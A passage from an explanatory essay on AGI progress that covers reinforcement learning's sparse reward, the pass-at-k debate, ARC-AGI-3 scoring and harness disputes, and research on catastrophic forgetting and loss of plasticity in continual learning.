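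If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The prior matters because it affects how often this happens. A model with a 25% chance of success gets at least one success in about 90% of groups of eight. With a chance of one in 1,000, that falls to 0.8% of groups, and with one in a million, to fewer than one group in 100,000. According to Brown's slides, R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question, which roughly doubles the last two figures but leaves them tiny. An agent that starts from nothing would learn nothing from nearly all its groups.

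R1-Zero's answers also got longer as they got more accurate. Brown is particularly interested in this because it means a model can use more computing time to produce better answers. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the company's olympiad model for hours. Today's harnesses can keep models working for days or weeks. An older way to use extra computation is to generate many answers and take the most common one. This raised the Minerva model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 samples. This method doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong, whereas a model that keeps reasoning may detect its mistake.

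### Whether one mark is enough

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects to RL because a final right-or-wrong mark carries so little information. At a 25% success rate, the average is

$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

A million attempts at that rate yield at most about 100 kilobytes, the size of a 17,000-word text file. The mark also doesn't identify which steps were good. In the simple update above, every token of a correct attempt gets the same advantage, so if the model produced a page of irrelevant reasoning before finding the answer, the update reinforces that page too. This tends to average out, because irrelevant reasoning also appears in failed attempts, but the averaging takes many attempts.

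Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, replied to this kind of objection in a September 2026 discussion that Patel hosted. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that a model that imitates written reasoning has to match every token, including incidental wording, and that this noise obscures the part that matters. He said that RL passes on only one bit of information, but it is the relevant one.

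It also takes few bits to make a choice. Picking one method out of a million takes about 20 bits. So a little information can be enough if the model already knows the methods and needs to find out which of them works, but it would be far too little to teach the model chemistry. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, accepted something like this in the same discussion. He said that RL changes the weights very little, which protects the model's general abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

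Developers now often add a stage between pretraining and RL, in which the model trains on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. Millidge also conceded that this stage gets the model 80% of the way to its final version. If that's right, RL deserves less credit for today's reasoning models than it usually gets. Karpathy's objection therefore seems correct about RL, but it is a much weaker objection to a plan in which RL comes last and most of the knowledge comes from somewhere else.

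Karpathy has changed his mind about how useful AI agents are. In October 2025 he called them "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* This suggests that a poor training signal is a bad guide to how useful the resulting system will be, though it doesn't answer his point about information.

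### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If RL mostly selects among things a model can already do, perhaps it never teaches the model anything new. Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL on a measure called pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, and with independent attempts, this is

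$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The models did better after RL when they had one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made existing solutions likelier. An invented example with two problems shows how the lead can change hands:

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
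|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Here RL has made the model much more reliable at A and eliminated its rare successes at B. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the human-feedback work behind ChatGPT, has noticed a similar narrowing in creative writing. According to 张, he said in the September discussion that models keep reusing the same themes and character names after RL.

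However, pass-at-k can overstate the original model's ability. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts, so some of these "existing solutions" may be lucky guesses if nobody has checked the working.

*ProRL*, another 2025 paper, reported the opposite result. After much longer RL training, its model solved problems that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it got. The dispute has continued, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites papers on both sides. One claims in its title that RL "amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining", and another that language models learn new skills in RL "by composing old ones".

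Composing old skills may explain how both results can be right. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, so it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and would count as having the ability under pass-at-k. If the solution takes ten steps instead, the original model's chance per attempt is one in ten billion, which is too small to detect in an experiment. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the chance of getting all ten right becomes 11%. RL has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem it had practically no chance of solving before. On this account, whether RL adds abilities depends partly on how long the test problems are.

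O'Neill said that the success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL, and that progress looks smooth only because developers average over dozens of tasks. The toy model above also improves very slowly and then suddenly, because with large groups of attempts its success rate climbs about 350 times faster at 50% than at 0.5%. But a model with a 0.5% success rate already has a 99% chance of solving the task within 1,000 attempts, so the jump to 90% barely changes its pass-at-1,000 score.

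Checking whether any of a system's many attempts is correct seems the wrong way to judge a system that people want to use. A thousand legal briefs are of little use if only five are good, especially as no program can pick out the five. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at paid work, and most of that work requires getting things right the first time or noticing mistakes. By that definition, Yue's finding is a fairly weak objection, although whether RL makes models reliable at work that no program can check is a separate question.

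The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who credits RL with discovery. In principle, a pretrained model could have produced one of the 2026 proofs with enough attempts, but so could the million monkeys on typewriters that Brown mentions in his interview. He says a better prior makes the monkeys faster. Measuring how much RL contributed to the proofs would require giving the same problems to the same models before RL, with the same computing budget, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

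### How close these researchers think AGI is

The boldest statement about the current path is the title of Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research: *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. In the same spring, Yao wrote that the field had a "working recipe" for tasks as different as software engineering, creative writing and using a mouse and keyboard. Neither statement means that AGI has arrived, because the right recipe can still need years of work.

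Brown has been unusually willing to commit to a test. In 2017 he said he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years, and that he would be very afraid of AGI if one did. By May 2026 he thought existing models could probably do it with enough scaffolding, meaning an elaborate harness. He told Chaubard that this probably wasn't enough for AGI and that he would want "a pretty light scaffold, if anything", but admitted that in 2017 he would have accepted the scaffolded version. So he has openly raised his standard a little, despite promising in the same conversation not to move the goalposts.

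He expects much more from the same methods. In his slides, he argues that developers can increase computing time much further, and he asks what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, or for new life-saving drugs.

Eight days after Astra's release, Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model comes out, people are blown away and say "This is AGI", and after a month or so "it starts to feel dumb" (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). He doesn't know how many more times this will happen. Models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive.

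Yet Schulman also thinks AI may surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three or four years, according to 张. That is a much higher standard than Brockman's, which doesn't require AI to outperform anyone, so the two forecasts don't strictly conflict. But Schulman's cycle is a good reason not to accept a declaration of AGI made on the day a model is released.

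His fellow guests have worries similar to those of Sutton, who rejects this path because the models don't learn on the job. O'Neill wonders how far the current approach is from the best learner that could run on a chip, and fears that getting closer may take new ideas that today's models can't supply. In Millidge's pessimistic scenario, AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but never generalises well enough to cope with the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely because he already sees some generalisation from RL. The obvious test is to put a model in environments it wasn't trained on.

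## What the ARC-AGI-3 results show about handling unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 with 135 games invented for the test, and players get no instructions. It measures how much experience a system needs to learn each game, compared with a person, because ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

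### Games without instructions

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so there is no time pressure. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The report lists four abilities a player needs: exploring to get information, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning a route to it while correcting mistakes.

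The designers tried to exclude anything a player might know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green doesn't mean "go". They rely on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would beat more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient about the easy first level.

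ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

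### How the scoring works

For each level that an AI completes, its score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's number (or the slower of the middle two).

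Suppose five people completed a level in 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40 actions, so h is 18. An AI that takes 24 actions scores (18/24)², or about 56%. With 36 actions it scores 25%, and with 180 it scores 1%. An AI that takes 12 would score 225%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps each level at 115%, so a very efficient solution to one level can't make up for much failure on others.

Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels but takes 24 actions on the last, where the baseline is 18, scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.5625)/15, or about 85%. If it never finishes the last level, it scores 67%. The total score is the average over all the games.

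The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it represents a fairly good player. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Very low scores are also hard to interpret, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A level finished at that limit scores 4%, so a system that learns slowly scores about the same as one that doesn't learn at all.

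### From under 1% to 100%

The scores below are for 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the AI companies' servers to test their models. The two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, differ in how much of its earlier work a model can use on its next turn.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.2% | Minimal prompt, no tools |
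| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | Minimal prompt, no tools |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The two early models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% with the Standard harness. They often noticed what a key did but couldn't work out how it helped them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions, acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. It then got stuck on the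 second level, which required pushing.

By November, Google's and Anthropic's best models had also passed 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Other new models scored far lower. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. The list doesn't include the harness used for each of these scores, so different settings may explain part of the gap.

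Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, in which the model sees a few solved examples and has to infer the rule. Doing well on puzzles that provide all the information therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can find the information for itself. This also means the ARC-AGI-3 results support a claim about a few leading models, not current AI in general.

### What the two harnesses measure

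With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it saved. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning state, which ARC Prize cannot read, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

The dispute over these settings began in July, when OpenAI investigated Sol's low score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,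 and it produced a sixth as much text.

This suggests that some of what looked like a failure to learn in the spring was forgetting. But forgetting can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.7 kept using its theory about teleporting when the game no longer supported it, and a better memory would not have corrected that.

ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, because harnesses built on people's understanding of certain games didn't carry over to others. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The Next Web reports that Nvidia later built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

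François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

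The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. It also tests a useful skill: whether a model can write down what it has learned well enough to continue from the notes. Astra's lower score suggests that its notes left out something it needed. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they kept their memory between moves. A person who could keep only a written note from one turn to the next would also have done worse. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products run them that way.

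The Next Web's headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model" is only half right, because Astra's 99.9% depended on both. The article correctly points out that many reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in two months. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games even when it had similar help with its memory, so the harness would not have been enough for the previous model to get almost everything right.

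It isn't clear which part of the Provider Adapter mattered most. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which was higher than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so keeping a continuous record of the game may have helped more than preserving the reasoning did.

### How Astra played

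ARC Prize examined Astra's maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, which scored 98.6%. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The overall score doesn't reflect the full size of this lead because the score for each level is capped. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the human baseline would earn 400% on a level.

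Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. It squared the ratio in the scoring formula to penalise this waste. Brute-force programs do waste actions, but the leading models mostly either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Their scores therefore mainly reflect how many levels they understand.

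Astra's notes show some of what it understood. In one game, it invented a shorthand for mechanisms that could grow and shrink, so that "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded three changes in the order it planned to make them. Other notes listed the position of each control, or recorded where the player was, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

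In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote different programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the patrols. It then wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra thus checked its beliefs against the consequences of its own actions, at least within a single game. Richard Sutton has objected that a language model cannot do this. Human testers had no such tools, so the trial isn't a fair comparison of efficiency.

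Marcus, who has long campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated by the notes. He also wrote that nobody knows how robust the ability is, which he called the key question. A model that can describe a sliding mechanism in eight symbols may not be able to do the same for a hospital ward, where the objects and rules aren't obvious.

Astra was much more expensive than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. This understates the gap, because most of the fee paid people for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

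The technical report accepts that efficiency could also mean using less data, time or computing, and calls counting only actions an "opinionated decision". That decision was sensible for measuring how much a system learns from each experience. But the claim that Astra learns as efficiently as a person is true only of the number of moves, not of the cost. The cost matters less for a drug trial, where every experiment is expensive, than for routine office work, where a company could hire a person instead.

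### Whether the games were really unfamiliar

A company could raise its score by generating millions of similar games and training a model on them. The model would then have much less to learn when it played the real ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name.

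OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra is too brief to rule out training on lookalike games. ARC Prize argued in its technical report that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how much the model already knows about a domain. The games contain almost no domain knowledge, so Astra's performance is strong evidence against that view unless OpenAI trained it on lookalikes, which would make the evidence weak.

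The semi-private games could also have leaked. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests not to retain them, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time. To detect leaks, it compares scores on the semi-private and public games. In the spring, it described the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but its current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The designers may have misjudged the difficulty at first, but a leak would also make the semi-private games appear easier.

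ARC Prize's annual competition uses another 55 games, which ARC Prize guards more closely, and the entries run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. This provides some reassurance that a system can handle most of these games without having seen them.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its ideas a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It didn't train any weights on the test games.

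These entries show that an AI can learn new games without a leak or a giant computer. But their developers built them for this benchmark, so their results are weak evidence of whether the systems could learn anything else. Astra's result is more impressive in that respect, because the same model also does mathematics and office work.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and that he had brought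 forward his forecast for AGI.

Some people see this as evasive. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, argued that a model and harness that pass the most famous test of progress towards AGI are probably AGI in effect. ARC Prize had invited this reading when it published its human data and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and AI on these games proved that AGI had not arrived, it is natural to conclude that closing the gap proves that it has.

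But that doesn't follow, because learning unfamiliar games efficiently can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Before anyone came close to a high score, ARC Prize also said that a high score would not be enough, so it hasn't moved the threshold in the way Forrester accuses Marcus of doing.

The technical report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that needs new versions of the test. This is a weakness in ARC Prize's position, because if each solved test only leads to another, it could keep denying that AGI has arrived for as long as it can think of new tests. The denial is reasonable only while ARC Prize can find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the best models don't. ARC-AGI-3 met that condition in March but no longer does.

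### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says it is cautious because the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one good experiment can settle a rule. Most practical knowledge is harder to get. If half of patients usually recover and a new treatment raises this to 60%, a doctor would need to treat about 200 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Someone who learns quickly from clear feedback may still be bad at deciding how much to trust a noisy result.

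The games are closed-ended because each level has a winning condition that a designer chose. ARC Prize calls one of its four abilities "goal-setting", but the player only works out the designer's goal. Astra's score therefore doesn't resolve Will Conner's objection to the argument in *Nature*, which was that general intelligence may require forming new goals. It also doesn't show whether a model can recognize a badly chosen goal, which matters in any job where the customer asks for the wrong thing.

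Players can also undo some moves or restart a level, so the worst outcome of a mistake is a lower score. In a company's accounts or a chemistry laboratory, trying a button to see what it does can cause irreversible damage. An agent that explores well in a game might need to be far more cautious in those settings, and ARC-AGI-3 does not reward it for learning when to be cautious.

The games are short. The designers intended people to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. The Standard harness carries a model's notes from level to level within a game, so the benchmark tests whether a system can build on what it has just learned. But it scores each game separately, so it can't show whether playing the first 54 games makes a system better at the 55th.

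## Whether a system that stops learning after training can be general

Winning a game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a few minutes of learning, but mastering a job can take years. A new accountant gradually learns which clients pay late, which manager wants to see every invoice and which shortcuts cause trouble at the end of the tax year. A language model can keep notes about all this, but its weights don't change unless its developer trains it again. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls it weird to expect PhD-level expertise from "something that doesn't learn at all anymore".

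A system that stops learning after training lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to learn during use without losing what it learned before. Hendrycks and colleagues include storing new memories in their definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention continual learning, so a system without it would meet the charter's definition if it could still outperform people at most paid work.

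Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a system that stops learning after training can be general. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI was not close if they weren't. But the effort could be worthwhile either way, because teaching Excel once and copying the result to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. Employers also like to hire people who already know Excel, even though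 others could learn it on the job.

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated his objection that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. But he now thinks AI will soon do AI research itself and compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

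### A world bigger than the agent

Javed and Sutton base their view that learning can never stop on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. This is partly because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. Everything an agent knows is therefore an approximation. An agent does best by fitting that approximation to the part of the world it is in, and refitting it when it moves or the world changes.

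Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet, so the brain can replace what it learned even after that has held true for 20 years.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it implies only that an agent has to adapt, not that its weights have to change. A thermostat responds to changing weather by following a fixed rule, and a language model can likewise adapt through its context. Javed accepts that some learning can happen in the context but thinks the weights must be able to change too. His case is strongest when new facts contradict something the model learned thoroughly in training, because information in the context then has to compete with what the weights still encode.

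### Why continued training erases old knowledge

A company could simply adjust a model's weights after every conversation. A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what goes wrong. It forecasts how many days a delivery will take, and after each delivery training moves w a tenth of the way towards the actual number, y:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(y - w)$$

A model forecasts delivery times with a single number, w, and each delivery moves w a tenth of the way toward the actual time. Supplier A always takes 10 days, so w settles at 10. The business then switches to supplier B, who takes 2 days. After 20 deliveries from B, w is 2 + 8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 3. The forecast is now nearly right for B, but the model would also predict 3 days for A. Losing earlier learning by training on new data is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Alternating between the suppliers wouldn't help, because w would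 hover around 6 and be wrong about both.

A bigger model has room for both facts but can still forget. With a second weight, v, that counts only for supplier B, the forecast is w for A and w + v for B. Setting w to 10 and v to −8 would make both forecasts right. But if w starts at 10 and v at 0, and the model trains only on B's deliveries, each correction changes both weights equally until w is 6 and v is −4. The forecast for B is then right, but the forecast for A has dropped from 10 days to 6, an error that can't be detected from B's deliveries.

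Mixing in some of A's old deliveries would fix this, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. For large changes, developers have usually discarded the old network and trained a new one on everything, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*).

Sutton's remedy is to give each weight its own step size, the number set to 0.1 above. If w's step size were a hundredth of v's, training on B would leave w at 9.92 and v at −7.92, and the forecast for A would hardly change. The algorithm has to learn which weights to protect. It can do this by lowering a weight's step size when corrections to that weight keep reversing direction, a sign that the weight has settled, and raising the step size when the corrections keep going the same way. If supplier A slowed down to 14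 days, w could start changing again.

Choosing step sizes is hard when a system learns from one example at a time, because there is no batch to average out a bad correction. Suppose a forecast is w times an input x. With a step size of 0.1, the usual correction to w removes a tenth of the error when x is 1, but changes the forecast by ten times the error when x is 10. In July 2026, Sutton and four co-authors presented a method that starts with how much of the error to remove and calculates the step size from that. According to the abstract published by Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, reinforcement learning agents using the method often did about as well as agents that learn from batches or stored experience.

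### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning anything new. This problem, called *loss of plasticity*, is less well known than forgetting. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 with a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, took a test on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting the old pairs couldn't lower the score.

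The networks got up to 88% of the test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

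The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models from human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the ant got worse and worse at adapting. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every time. Most of the network's artificial neurons had gone dormant, contributing almost nothing whatever the input.

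*Continual backpropagation*, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, is ordinary training plus a slow replacement of units that seem useless. It tracks the utility of each unit with a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.15 to the average. Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb what the network already does, and exempts the unit from replacement for a while so it has time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

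With this change, the networks kept learning. The paper's results are less clear-cut than its abstract, which says that only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. A plain penalty on large weights kept one network improving through at least 5,000 picture tasks. The penalty worked less well for the ant, because it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

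Continual backpropagation doesn't cure forgetting, and may sometimes cause it. A unit's utility falls to about 0.004% of its former value after 1,000 updates without activity, so the algorithm may replace a unit that an old task still needs. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" if the algorithm is combined with separate step sizes, but he still hopes to build that combination in the next couple of years. Other researchers are still adjusting the rule for choosing which units to replace. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), for example, compares each unit's utility with the average for its layer.

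### Oak Lab's plan

Constantin reports that Sutton left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company, for Oak Lab, which aims to build that combination. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers couldn't add these algorithms to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because it must learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. If he is right, companies can't test the idea cheaply on the models they already have.

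According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab also hopes to run an agent with a trillion weights on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since storing the weights in memory would probably use more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could work in five to ten years. Sutton supports this by saying that computers improve a hundredfold in that time if they double every 18 months. That is true for ten years, but five years would give only a tenfold improvement. Low power matters if each user has a separate model that keeps learning, because users could no longer share one set of weights on a company's servers.

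### Whether language models lose plasticity

Dohare and colleagues could not afford to run their experiments on large language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a version on models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one after another, starting with English and Chinese, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy, so the original was never trained on Vietnamese.

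At first, practice with other languages generally helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it, and smaller models did so sooner. The smallest declined after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh. The turning point roughly followed a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline starts is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.8269, so doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With this exponent, a model with a billion weights would last for 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

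Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the problem, but their formula predicts that a model with a trillion weights would not decline until about 540 trillion tokens. OpenAI reports training Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A trillion-weight model is about 3,000 times larger than the largest model used to fit the formula, which is too far to rely on the prediction, but the formula gives no reason to expect that the biggest models are about to stop learning. The measured effects were also small. The 314-million-weight model's score on Vietnamese improved by just over 1.5% before it began to get worse.

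The cause is still unclear. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to deteriorate. Models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole explanation. All the models already had a mild form of the penalty on large weights that had worked for the picture tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty or continual backpropagation but tested neither, so this experiment doesn't show whether Sutton's cure works in language models.

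### Notes and retraining as substitutes

A model may not need to change its weights in use, because new knowledge can go into its context instead. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games that way, and did best when the harness preserved its reasoning between turns. Users can also read, correct and delete knowledge kept as notes, and a model whose weights never change can't suffer catastrophic forgetting or lose plasticity.

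In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel responds by imagining saxophone lessons taught through written notes. A student who has never played tries once and writes notes. The next beginner reads them and tries, and so on. No amount of notes would make the last student a good player.

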